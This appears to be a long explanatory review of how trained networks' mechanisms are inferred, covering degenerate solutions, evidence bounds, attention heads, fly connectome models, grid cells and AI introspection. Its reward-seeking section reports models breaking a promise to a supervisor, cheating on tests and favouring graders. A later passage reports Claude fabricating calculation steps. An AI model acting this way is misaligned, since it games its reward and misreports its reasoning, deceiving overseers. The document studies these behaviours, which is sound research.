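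Ger and Barak built two networks that shared the first four of the ten numbers and differed in some of the other six. The networks had identical outputs and identical internal activity, which two numbers describe at each moment. Adding noise to the inputs did not reveal a difference either. When the researchers then trained both networks to smooth a random signal, the networks' outputs diverged, and one network stopped improving for a while at a point where the other continued to improve. Ger and Barak call this *perturbation-by-learning*, and suggest that watching how an animal learns could reveal differences in its wiring that static recordings miss.

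The hidden numbers can also hold traces of past training, though not in every network. Very small training steps leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so a two-weight network that learns to output 2x, then 3x, then 2x again returns to its earlier weights, which hold no trace of learning 3x. Ger and Barak derive a general form of this rule for their linear networks and show that random errors in the training targets break it.

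The rule does not hold at all in nonlinear networks. The researchers used their reduced equations to simulate ten pairs of identical networks. One network in each pair first learned to hold a signal in memory and the other to add up its inputs, and then both learned the same new task. With a little noise added, a simple classifier could still identify a network's first task from the numbers that don't affect its outputs, but it did no better than chance using the numbers that do.

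### The price of establishing a mechanism

These comparisons relied on complete access to very small networks. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism by experiment. They find that this depends on a single quantity, D*.

Suppose an experimenter is testing the claim that some pair of components carries a network's answer. In each trial, the experimenter chooses an input, perhaps changes something inside the network, and records the result. Every possible mechanism assigns a probability to each result. The KL divergence between the true mechanism and a rival is the logarithm of the true mechanism's probability for a result divided by the rival's, averaged over the results that the true mechanism produces. It measures how much evidence one trial gives against the rival on average, and it is zero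 if the two mechanisms assign the same probabilities to the results.

Only rivals that would make the claim false matter. The experimenter picks the mix of trials that does best against the rival that is hardest to rule out, and D* is the evidence per trial against that rival. In symbols:

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any rival mechanism under which the claim is false, wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of that action's results. If no rival is the closest, the minimum means the value approached by closer and closer rivals.

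Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. If D* is zero, a procedure that keeps to this limit will also assert the true claim with probability at most α, however many trials it runs. If D* is above zero, any such procedure that is sure to eventually assert the true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues prove both results and show that a well-designed experiment approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

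For α = 5%, the natural logarithm of 1/α is about 3. Suppose a certain set of components carries the answer on 95% of prompts, and the claim is that some set does so on more than 90%. If no other set comes close, the alternative hardest to rule out is a mechanism in which this set carries the answer on exactly 90%. Then D* is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10), or about 0.0167, and the experimenter needs at least about 180 trials. If the set carries the answer on only 91% of prompts, its margin over 90% is one-fifth as large, D* falls to about 0.00057, and the minimum number of trials rises about 29-fold, to about 5,200.

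The lopsided network's first weight is greater than 2, but the balanced network is a rival for which that claim is false. Both networks output 2x, so D* is zero for anyone who can only choose inputs and read outputs.

He and colleagues give a less obvious example. One network has four units with feedback, and each unit switches on when an odd number of the other three are on. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Units in both networks occasionally make errors. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give exactly the same probabilities. But they differ in *integrated information*, a measure of how much of a system's influence on its own states would be lost under the least damaging way of cutting it into parts. One theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. The network with feedback has 0.28 bits and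 the chain has zero, but an experimenter limited to those inputs and outputs could never establish that either network's integrated information is above zero.

Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The outputs also match only at that one delay.

Recording only some of a network's units may not be enough to identify its mechanism. In a five-unit network of the same type with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length can reveal nothing about the hidden pair beyond the product of two numbers that describe how reliably they work. The two-weight network has the same problem, because its outputs depend only on the product of its weights. An experimenter who can set one of the hidden units can distinguish between pairs of numbers that have the same product.

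### Counting attention heads

Language models have components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position. He and colleagues tested which heads carry the answer in unfinished sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. In "Anna and Paul sat down to eat, and Paul passed the salt to", for example, the next word should be "Anna". They replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last word with those from a prompt that called for the other name. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the other name on more than 90% of prompts.

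They applied the test to ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 144 heads. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. A single head was enough in two models, a pair in four models, and a set of three in three models. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

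The cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, since a pair of heads that works on 89% of prompts fails and one that works on 91% passes. But the best single head worked on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another, a difference far too large for the cut-off to explain. The number of heads is still a crude description of a mechanism. The test replaced outputs only at the last word, so it reveals little about the earlier steps. Two models could use the same algorithm spread over different numbers of heads, or different algorithms that happen to end in the same number of heads.

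The mechanism can also change within one training run while the behaviour stays nearly the same. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

For the ten Pythia models, the researchers had tables of results on fixed sets of prompts. No such table exists for a new model, so they also ran live tests on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. A search proposed sets of heads, and a pilot study estimated how well they worked. The researchers then wrote down each claim, such as "at most k heads are enough", and predicted how many trials certifying it would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 live interventions for each. The predicted ranges were meant to contain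 the actual number of trials 80% of the time and did so for 89% of the certified claims.

An easier method is to test the candidate sets on 100 prompts and treat the measured success rates as the true rates. In simulations with GPT-2 models, this led to accepting false claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

Showing that no smaller set would be enough takes much more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every one. In the live tests, this took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for pairs.

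The live certificates took about 340,000 interventions, while the search and the pilot study took about 8 million on stored activations, so most of the interventions went into finding claims worth testing. A certificate can confirm that three heads are enough, but it doesn't explain what they compute.

### How far behaviour narrows the options

Behaviour can still rule out many mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that many algorithms can solve the same task, but argue that researchers separate the study of behaviour too sharply from the study of mechanisms. A benchmark score is a poor guide to the mechanism because it reduces behaviour to a single number. Researchers can learn more from strange results in edge cases, how performance breaks down, and other signs of a particular algorithm.

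For example, a program that adds digit by digit but doesn't carry will answer 42 + 36 correctly but give 75 for 47 + 38, so its errors point to the missing step. Timing can also help distinguish methods. A machine that adds prices by counting up one penny at a time takes longer as the prices rise, whereas one that adds digit by digit takes longer only when there are more digits.

Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that was. It correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. They conclude that the model used different algorithms for the two questions. That doesn't quite follow, because a single adding procedure would make the same mistake if an earlier step passed it a wrong number. The errors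 are still evidence against the simplest account, in which the model extracts the numbers correctly and always adds them in the same way. A later model that answers both questions correctly would not provide this evidence, even if its internal workings were just as disorderly.

Training many networks on the same task can show which parts of a mechanism the task determines. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, the slowest at 4 to 7 cycles a second and the fastest at 30 to 50. A network could switch by bringing in different units, shifting the average level of activity, or changing the relative timing of its units so that some oscillations cancelled out. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied between networks, but in every network the slowest rhythm had a largely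 separate group of units. The networks were scored only on the rhythm of their combined output, so something about the task or the architecture must favour that arrangement.

Biologists have found similar variation in nervous systems. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss a screen of 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit, which produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. Versions whose connection strengths differed by up to a factor of 100 produced the same rhythm. In experiments on another crab circuit, two versions that worked alike under normal conditions behaved differently under one disturbance but remained indistinguishable under another. Paclet and Duprat conclude that counting the versions that work can't show whether they are interchangeable. To find out, researchers have to test them under conditions that weren't used to select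 them, and the result can depend on which conditions they choose.

### Reward-seeking as a test case

Some mechanisms produce the same behaviour throughout training only because training never includes a situation where they would behave differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two strategies lead to different behaviour if the coin is moved.

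It is harder to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it expects its grader to reward. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so more training examples of that kind won't help. A prompt can tell the model that the grader rewards something else, but this test is unreliable because a capable model may recognise it. In one transcript, a model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

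The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a way around this problem. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents about what authorities prefer. They trained one copy of the model under study on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks. If the first copy did so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would produce a gap in the other direction.

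The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early experiments with documents about a single authority, models tended to infer that other authorities wanted the same thing, so a model that served users could look just like one that served the grader. The documents also describe only what the authorities prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

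Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over three points of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

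The researchers also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time after training on documents with those preferences reversed. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have taken the late version for a fairly honest model.

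To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users scored slightly in the grader's favour, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's existing leanings. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one aspect of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

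The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and other training setups could give different results. Training on the documents also produces a new model, which the researchers did not broadly check for unrelated differences from the original. If the method finds no gap, the model may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed what it acts on.

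The method measures only outputs, but it has to change the weights to get them. Ger and Barak also used further training to distinguish networks that had behaved alike. The method's results count against any account of the late o3 version in which keeping a promise has nothing to do with what the grader rewards. They do not identify the components responsible or explain why the model follows the grader. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to stop training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader has influence over the model.

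## When training on a task does predict a mechanism: the fly's visual system

Many mechanisms can give the same outputs, but other knowledge about a system, such as which parts connect to which, may rule most of them out. Training a model with the same connections on the right task might then lead to a mechanism close to the real one. The most detailed test of this idea uses the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the *connectome*, or wiring diagram, of the fly's motion-detecting circuits. They trained the network to detect motion in video, without recordings of neural activity, and then checked whether its neurons responded as the fly's do.

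### Measured wiring and 734 free numbers

An electron microscope can show where one neuron contacts another and how many of these contacts, or synapses, they share, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds. Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring from microscope data and used training to set most of the missing properties.

The researchers combined several partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes signals from the eye. The lobe consists of nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye, so they could repeat the same local wiring 721 times. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections.

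Each model neuron has a voltage V, which changes over time according to a simple rule:

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + Σ s × n × max(V′, 0)

Without input, the voltage returns to a resting level V₀ at a speed set by the time constant τ. The sum runs over the neurons that connect to this one. For each, V′ is its voltage, n is the number of synapses it makes, and s is the strength of a single synapse, which is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. A neuron whose voltage is below zero sends no signal.

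The connectome supplied the synapse counts n, and data on the neurons' transmitters and receptors supplied the sign of the synapse strength s. Neurons of one type had the same time constant τ and resting level V₀, and all connections from one type to another had the same s. A connection with ten synapses was therefore always twice as strong as one with five between the same two types. The model treats the two compartments of one cell type separately, so training had to find 65 time constants, 65 resting levels and 604 synapse strengths, 734 numbers in all. Without the connectome, it would have had to find well over a million.

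The researchers trained the model by feeding clips from the animated film *Sintel* to its photoreceptors. A small second network, the decoder, used the activity of the model's inner neurons to estimate how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received the activity at only one instant at a time, so it could not compare successive moments, and the fly-like network had to detect the motion. Backpropagation adjusted the 734 numbers and the decoder's weights to reduce the error in these estimates.

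### Predictions about single neurons

Training can produce different values for the same 734 numbers, so Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network. They compared the ten that did best at the task with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

Some visual neurons respond more strongly when their part of the scene gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30.

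The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. In the models, as in real flies, both types were sensitive to the direction of motion, while the cells that feed into them were not.

These predictions included an explanation of how the cells work. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from cells that respond to the centre of its patch of the scene, and slower inhibition from cells that respond to the area just above. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the excitation acts before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the slow inhibition first, so the inhibition and excitation arrive closer together and largely cancel. Experiments on real T4 cells had found the same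 fast excitation and delayed, offset inhibition.

Some predictions were wrong. The best group of models predicted that Tm4 cells would respond to brief flashes in the opposite way to real ones. The models also suggested that five cell types not known to detect motion might do so, which experimenters can now check.

### What wiring and training each contributed

To find out which ingredients mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues removed them one at a time. A version with the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still accurately predicted whether cells prefer light or dark. It poorly predicted which cells are sensitive to the direction of motion and which direction they prefer.

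The 32 correct answers are therefore weaker evidence for the value of training than they first appear. Knowing which connections excite and which inhibit was enough to predict light and dark preferences, because each inhibitory step along a path reverses the response. A cell that light reaches through one inhibitory connection prefers darkness, and a cell that it reaches through two prefers light. The direction-sensitive cells, which the untrained version missed, are stronger evidence for training.

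Trained models also predicted neural activity poorly when the researchers specified only which cell types connect, and not which individual neurons. Wiring between individual neurons was enough to predict which cells are sensitive to direction, but predicting the preferred direction also required synapse counts. Merging the four subtypes of T4 neurons into one type did not worsen the predictions, but merging all the excitatory types into one, and all the inhibitory types into another, made them about as bad as with random values.

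Comparisons of this kind can mislead if researchers tune a model on the real wiring and then reuse the settings for other wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, showed this with the same fly model. A mirror-image version of the connectome can do the motion task almost as well as the original. But when Liu kept the settings that training had found for the original, the mirror image did worse than a shuffled connectome in all 50 models. In a model of the fly's centre for learning odours, one part of the real wiring gave 0.09 higher accuracy than a shuffled version, but 0.09 lower accuracy once Liu allowed only settings that agreed with brain imaging. At the setting the imaging indicated, the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all, so the fault probably lies in the model rather than the fly. Other claims about wiring held up in every comparison, including one about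 the circuit that tracks the fly's heading.

Lappalainen and colleagues largely avoided this bias because they trained each version with reduced wiring separately and judged it against recordings from real neurons. Task performance would have been a much less informative test. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, to add numbers with a total of up to 100. It answered 93% of new sums correctly, compared with 68% for rewired versions in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections.

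Training a network with the fly's real wiring to add two-digit numbers does not show that flies can add them. The wiring evidently has some useful organisation, but Cho and colleagues trained a separate strength for each of 25.6 million connections, so the network could learn computations that no fly performs. The motion model had only 734 free parameters, and biologists already knew that its circuit detects motion.

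### Where the fifty models disagree

Even with only 734 numbers to train, the models did not all reach the same solution. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 models by how one subtype of T4 responded and found three clusters. The cell preferred upward motion in one cluster, as it does in the fly (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion in another (5.316), and had no preference in the third (5.357). The cluster that matched the fly had the lowest error, but it was less than 0.4% below that of the cluster with the direction reversed.

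The difference came from two types of inhibitory cell, Mi4 and Mi9. In the fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to darkness. The models with downward-preferring cells had these responses reversed, which put the delayed inhibition on the wrong side. These models still detected motion using the fly's wiring, but by a different mechanism from the fly's.

Across the whole ensemble, models with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction sensitivity (correlation 0.60). Choosing the ten best models therefore helped, but it didn't remove the ambiguity. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in the 50 released models. Of these 400 directions, 190 were within 45 degrees of the correct one, compared with about 100 expected from random guessing. The models had learned something real about the fly, but any one of them is an unreliable guide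 to a particular cell. Among the ten models that the release ranks best, 51 of 80 directions were correct when Dhawan tested them with moving edges.

Dhawan also silenced the T4 and T5 cells, which largely destroyed the tested motion response in 40 of the 50 models but left it mostly intact in two. This test is imperfect because silencing those cells also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. In a second test, Dhawan left on only the cell types that anatomists assign to the motion pathways. The T4 and T5 cells kept most of their direction tuning in just four models, so most of the models evidently relied on cells outside those pathways.

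The models also failed a test based on an illusion. Real flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps as if it were moving, and this response depends heavily on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would indicate motion in the same direction as the fly's response. Three did so for one orientation of the ramps, and three others did so for the other orientation. Training the models to estimate true motion may have made them less susceptible to the illusion, but Dhawan's experiments don't establish this.

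### How a few recordings can settle the matter

A single measurement can rule out a cluster of models. If an experimenter records the T4 subtype and finds that it prefers upward motion, they can reject the models with the opposite preference. This also eliminates those models' wrong predictions about Mi4 and Mi9 without the need to record either cell type.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of how many recordings are necessary. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", as a stand-in for a brain, and a second, the "student", as a model of it. The student has the same wiring but doesn't start with the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. Their related paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent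 networks*, reports that wiring and task together often don't determine a network's activity, so a student can share both with its teacher and still work differently inside. Training the student to match recordings of a small number of the teacher's neurons can remove this ambiguity.

The two-weight network that doubles its input is a simple example of why. Its wiring and task require only that the weights multiply to 2, but we can calculate the first weight from one recording of the hidden activation, then divide 2 by it to get the second.

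In a larger network, the number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns make up the activity, not on how many neurons there are. In a compass circuit, for example, a single bump of activity moves around a ring as the animal turns. A few patterns describe that bump whether the ring has 50 neurons or 5,000. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory on teachers built from the real connectomes of the fly larva's movement circuits and the adult fly's compass. Recording a small number of neurons let them infer the activity of the others well above chance. This failed when the student didn't have the connectome. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record.

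Wiring and task together predict neurons' activity better when each neuron has few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their neurons from the wiring and the task alone. The correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Synapse counts gave the fly model partial information about connection strength, because they show the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types.

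A model can also be fitted directly to recordings, as *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe* does with 138 free parameters. But those recordings can then no longer serve as an independent test of the model, as they could if it had been trained on a task instead. The wiring diagram may also contain errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the fly's compass wiring, from four flies, and reports that differences between reconstructions can be as large as those between individual flies and can make trained models fail.

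### Grid cells and the choice of target

Researchers have also claimed that task training can predict brain activity without measurements of the brain's wiring. Their main example was *grid cells*, neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches any point on a regular triangular lattice covering the floor. Several groups reported that similar units appear in networks trained on *path integration*, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because they are a natural solution to that task.

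*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to track it to within 10 centimetres. But few had anything like a grid cell, even though the researchers mainly tried settings that had produced grid cells before and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the test for grid cells.

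Whether grid cells appeared depended on how a network had to report its position. They did not appear in networks that had to output plain coordinates, or in networks with many output units that each responded in a simple bump around one location. They did appear when the target for each output unit was a bump surrounded by a ring of suppression. These output units are supposed to resemble *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring.

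Theorists already knew why the ring might matter. In older, hand-built models of grid cells, neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away, so activity breaks up into evenly spaced bumps. Training a network on targets of the same shape has much the same effect. A simple bump without the ring doesn't favour one spacing over another.

Even with the ring, the grids were fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a slightly different formula for it and searched closely through the settings that theory recommended. One run out of 1,086 beat the usual grid scores, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not. The grid's spacing depended on how wide the programmers had made the target bumps. Most networks had only one spacing, whereas the brain has several, each about 1.4 times the last. When the targets varied in size and number, as real place cells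 do, the networks tracked their position just as well, but the grid cells disappeared.

Earlier work had argued that hexagonal grids arise robustly once firing rates can't go below zero. Schaeffer and colleagues could reproduce its main results only with the special targets. Fiete says in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that when researchers relax these requirements, the networks usually don't produce grid cells, "even though they still solve the path integration task." Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues continued the dispute in a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023).

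Grid cells may still be related to path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells might appear more reliably if a network also had to represent a very large range of positions and correct its own errors. But the networks that did produce grid cells are poor evidence that path integration explains them, because they depended on a training target that the researchers would have had little reason to choose if they hadn't already been looking for grid cells. The fly model also needed something besides its task, but that was wiring measured with a microscope, which nobody adjusted to make T4 cells detect motion.

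### Constraints that hold up under disturbance

A model that matches normal activity may still have the wrong mechanism, and disturbing the system can expose this. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes such a test using *optogenetics*, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light. The researchers fitted their networks to recorded activity instead of training them only on a task, so the networks started with more information than the fly model had.

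The researchers first built two artificial circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In one circuit, area A drives area B and receives nothing back. In the other, the areas drive each other. The activity of the two circuits is almost identical when undisturbed, but silencing B has no effect on A in the first circuit and a small effect in the second. The researchers then fitted networks to recordings from each circuit and simulated switching B on or off. A standard recurrent network fitted the undisturbed recordings better than a biologically constrained one. But the standard networks' predictions of how the disturbance would change the frequency of responses in A were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

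The constrained networks also made better predictions about mice that had learned to lick a spout after a touch to a whisker. The researchers fitted the networks to recordings from six brain areas, then used them to predict how silencing each area would change the probability of licking. The constrained networks were off by about 16 percentage points, significantly less than the standard ones, but they underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

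Two constraints accounted for most of the improvement. Each neuron had to either excite all its targets or inhibit them all, as most real neurons do, and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area. These rules mattered because the experimenters silenced an area by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. In a network without the rules, those neurons might excite their neighbours or directly suppress a distant area, and either would make the prediction wrong. Making the neurons fire in realistic spikes helped much less, which suggests that modelling the connections the light acts through mattered more than general realism.

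Disturbances can also be part of the training. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* silenced types of visual neuron in male flies and recorded how their courtship changed. It then trained a network to reproduce this behaviour, switching off the matching unit for each silenced type. The network never received neural recordings, but its units' responses to artificial images largely matched those of the five real cell types recorded in the study. The training used only inputs and outputs, but some of the outputs came from flies with a known cell type silenced, which ties each unit to a particular cell type.

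Prior training is a less dependable constraint. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, trained a network of 100 neurons to move a simulated arm between any two points before it learned specific tasks, since a laboratory monkey already knows how to reach. This brought the network's activity closer to recordings from motor cortex on two tasks. On a third, in which two targets appeared at once, it made the activity less similar to the recordings, perhaps because the brain plans the sequence of reaches as a single movement.

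Training on a task is evidence about a mechanism, then, when independent measurements have already ruled out most of the alternatives that would do the task equally well. How much must be measured depends on the question. For the fly, the signs of the connections were enough to predict which cells prefer light, but choosing confidently between upward and downward motion required a recording. Few nervous systems have been measured in this much detail. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) reports that, for primates, models of the cortex built from its wiring and networks trained on tasks have so far developed separately, with only preliminary attempts to combine them.

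## How trained networks are compared with brains

Lappalainen and colleagues could compare a network with a brain cell by cell because microscopists had mapped the fly's wiring. Comparisons between language models and human brains are usually much looser. They start from the fact that nobody fully understands how either works, and people draw different conclusions from it. Some find it reassuring, since we trust one another without examining each other's neurons and could perhaps trust models in the same way. Others are hopeful because researchers can inspect a network in ways they can't inspect a living brain. Others doubt that access is the main difficulty and argue that brains may be easier to understand than networks, even though they are harder to inspect.

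### Trusting people without reading their neurons

In May 2024 Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, before an audience in Geneva. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, and Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied, "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said that people can nevertheless follow rules, and that we can ask them to explain why they think something. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

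Altman said in the same interview that the more people understand about what happens inside models, the better. He also told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people can understand these systems in important ways, though he doubted that the right question was what every artificial neuron does. In Fortune (2025), a neuroscientist at the company Cognitiv suggested that our poor understanding of AI systems might be one of their most brain-like features. That may be true, but it isn't reassuring by itself, because nobody understands a tiger's brain neuron by neuron either, and tigers are dangerous.

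As a defence of releasing models, Altman's remark assumes that we have good reason to trust people despite our ignorance of neurons, because they follow rules, they explain themselves and we know how they behave. It also assumes that models give us the same reason. We do trust people, within limits. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without scanning her brain, but it checks her licence first, and a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer.

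Rule-following and explanations are also only part of why we trust the surgeon. Her brain grew from nearly the same genes as ours and has nearly the same layout. She gets tired and feels pain, so anyone judging her can use their own mind as a rough model of hers. Other people have watched her work for years, and she could lose her career, reputation and liberty if she behaved badly. Many mechanisms could produce good conduct at a job interview, including careful pretence, but what we know about people in general makes most of them unlikely. The connectome narrowed the possible mechanisms for the fly model in roughly the same way.

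A language model shares much less of this background with us. It learned from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up some human habits of thought, but producing the same text doesn't require the same mechanism. Later in the interview, Altman similarly called it a mistake to assume that models resemble people in their thinking, capabilities or limitations, and said he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, our experience with people is a poor guide to when a model will stop following the rules.

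Incentives also may not work on models as they do on people. The prospect of losing her licence restrains a surgeon. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but whether that prospect restrains the model depends on its mechanism, which we don't know.

Models are easier to test than people, though. A developer can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, with small variations and no memory of earlier trials, which no employer can do with a job candidate. This partly supports Altman's claim about well-characterised behaviour. But developers can only test the situations they think of. Højmark and colleagues found that how often o3 broke a promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader's preferences.

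### How far to believe an explanation

People's explanations of their own behaviour are less reliable than Altman's remark suggests. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect. In other experiments, people who only heard a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about why people do things, without observing the actual causes.

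Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, did something similar when asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers who followed the model's computation found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the low nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

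Anthropic suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such a guide. If so, the model resembles the shoppers, who also gave the usual account of how such choices are made. However, Anthropic's method may introduce artefacts, and it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so a carrying step could in principle exist in the part it missed.

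Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be more informative than an explanation given afterwards, because the model may use it to reach the answer, but it can also mislead. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

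#### Planting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a model can ever report on its internal state, a researcher needs to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore inserted a known state into the model. In one example, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary text. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents "all capitals". He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added these numbers while it was processing the prompt, and asked whether it noticed anything.

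At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to notice one. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection immediately, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. It often added that the thought felt too intense or stood out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details.

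These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so after a "yes" the chance that there was an injection is at least 87%. A "no" lowers the chance only from 50% to about 45%. Someone who asks a model whether it has a hidden goal usually hopes for a "no", which was very weak evidence in this experiment. The most capable models Lindsey tested generally did best, so newer models may be more reliable.

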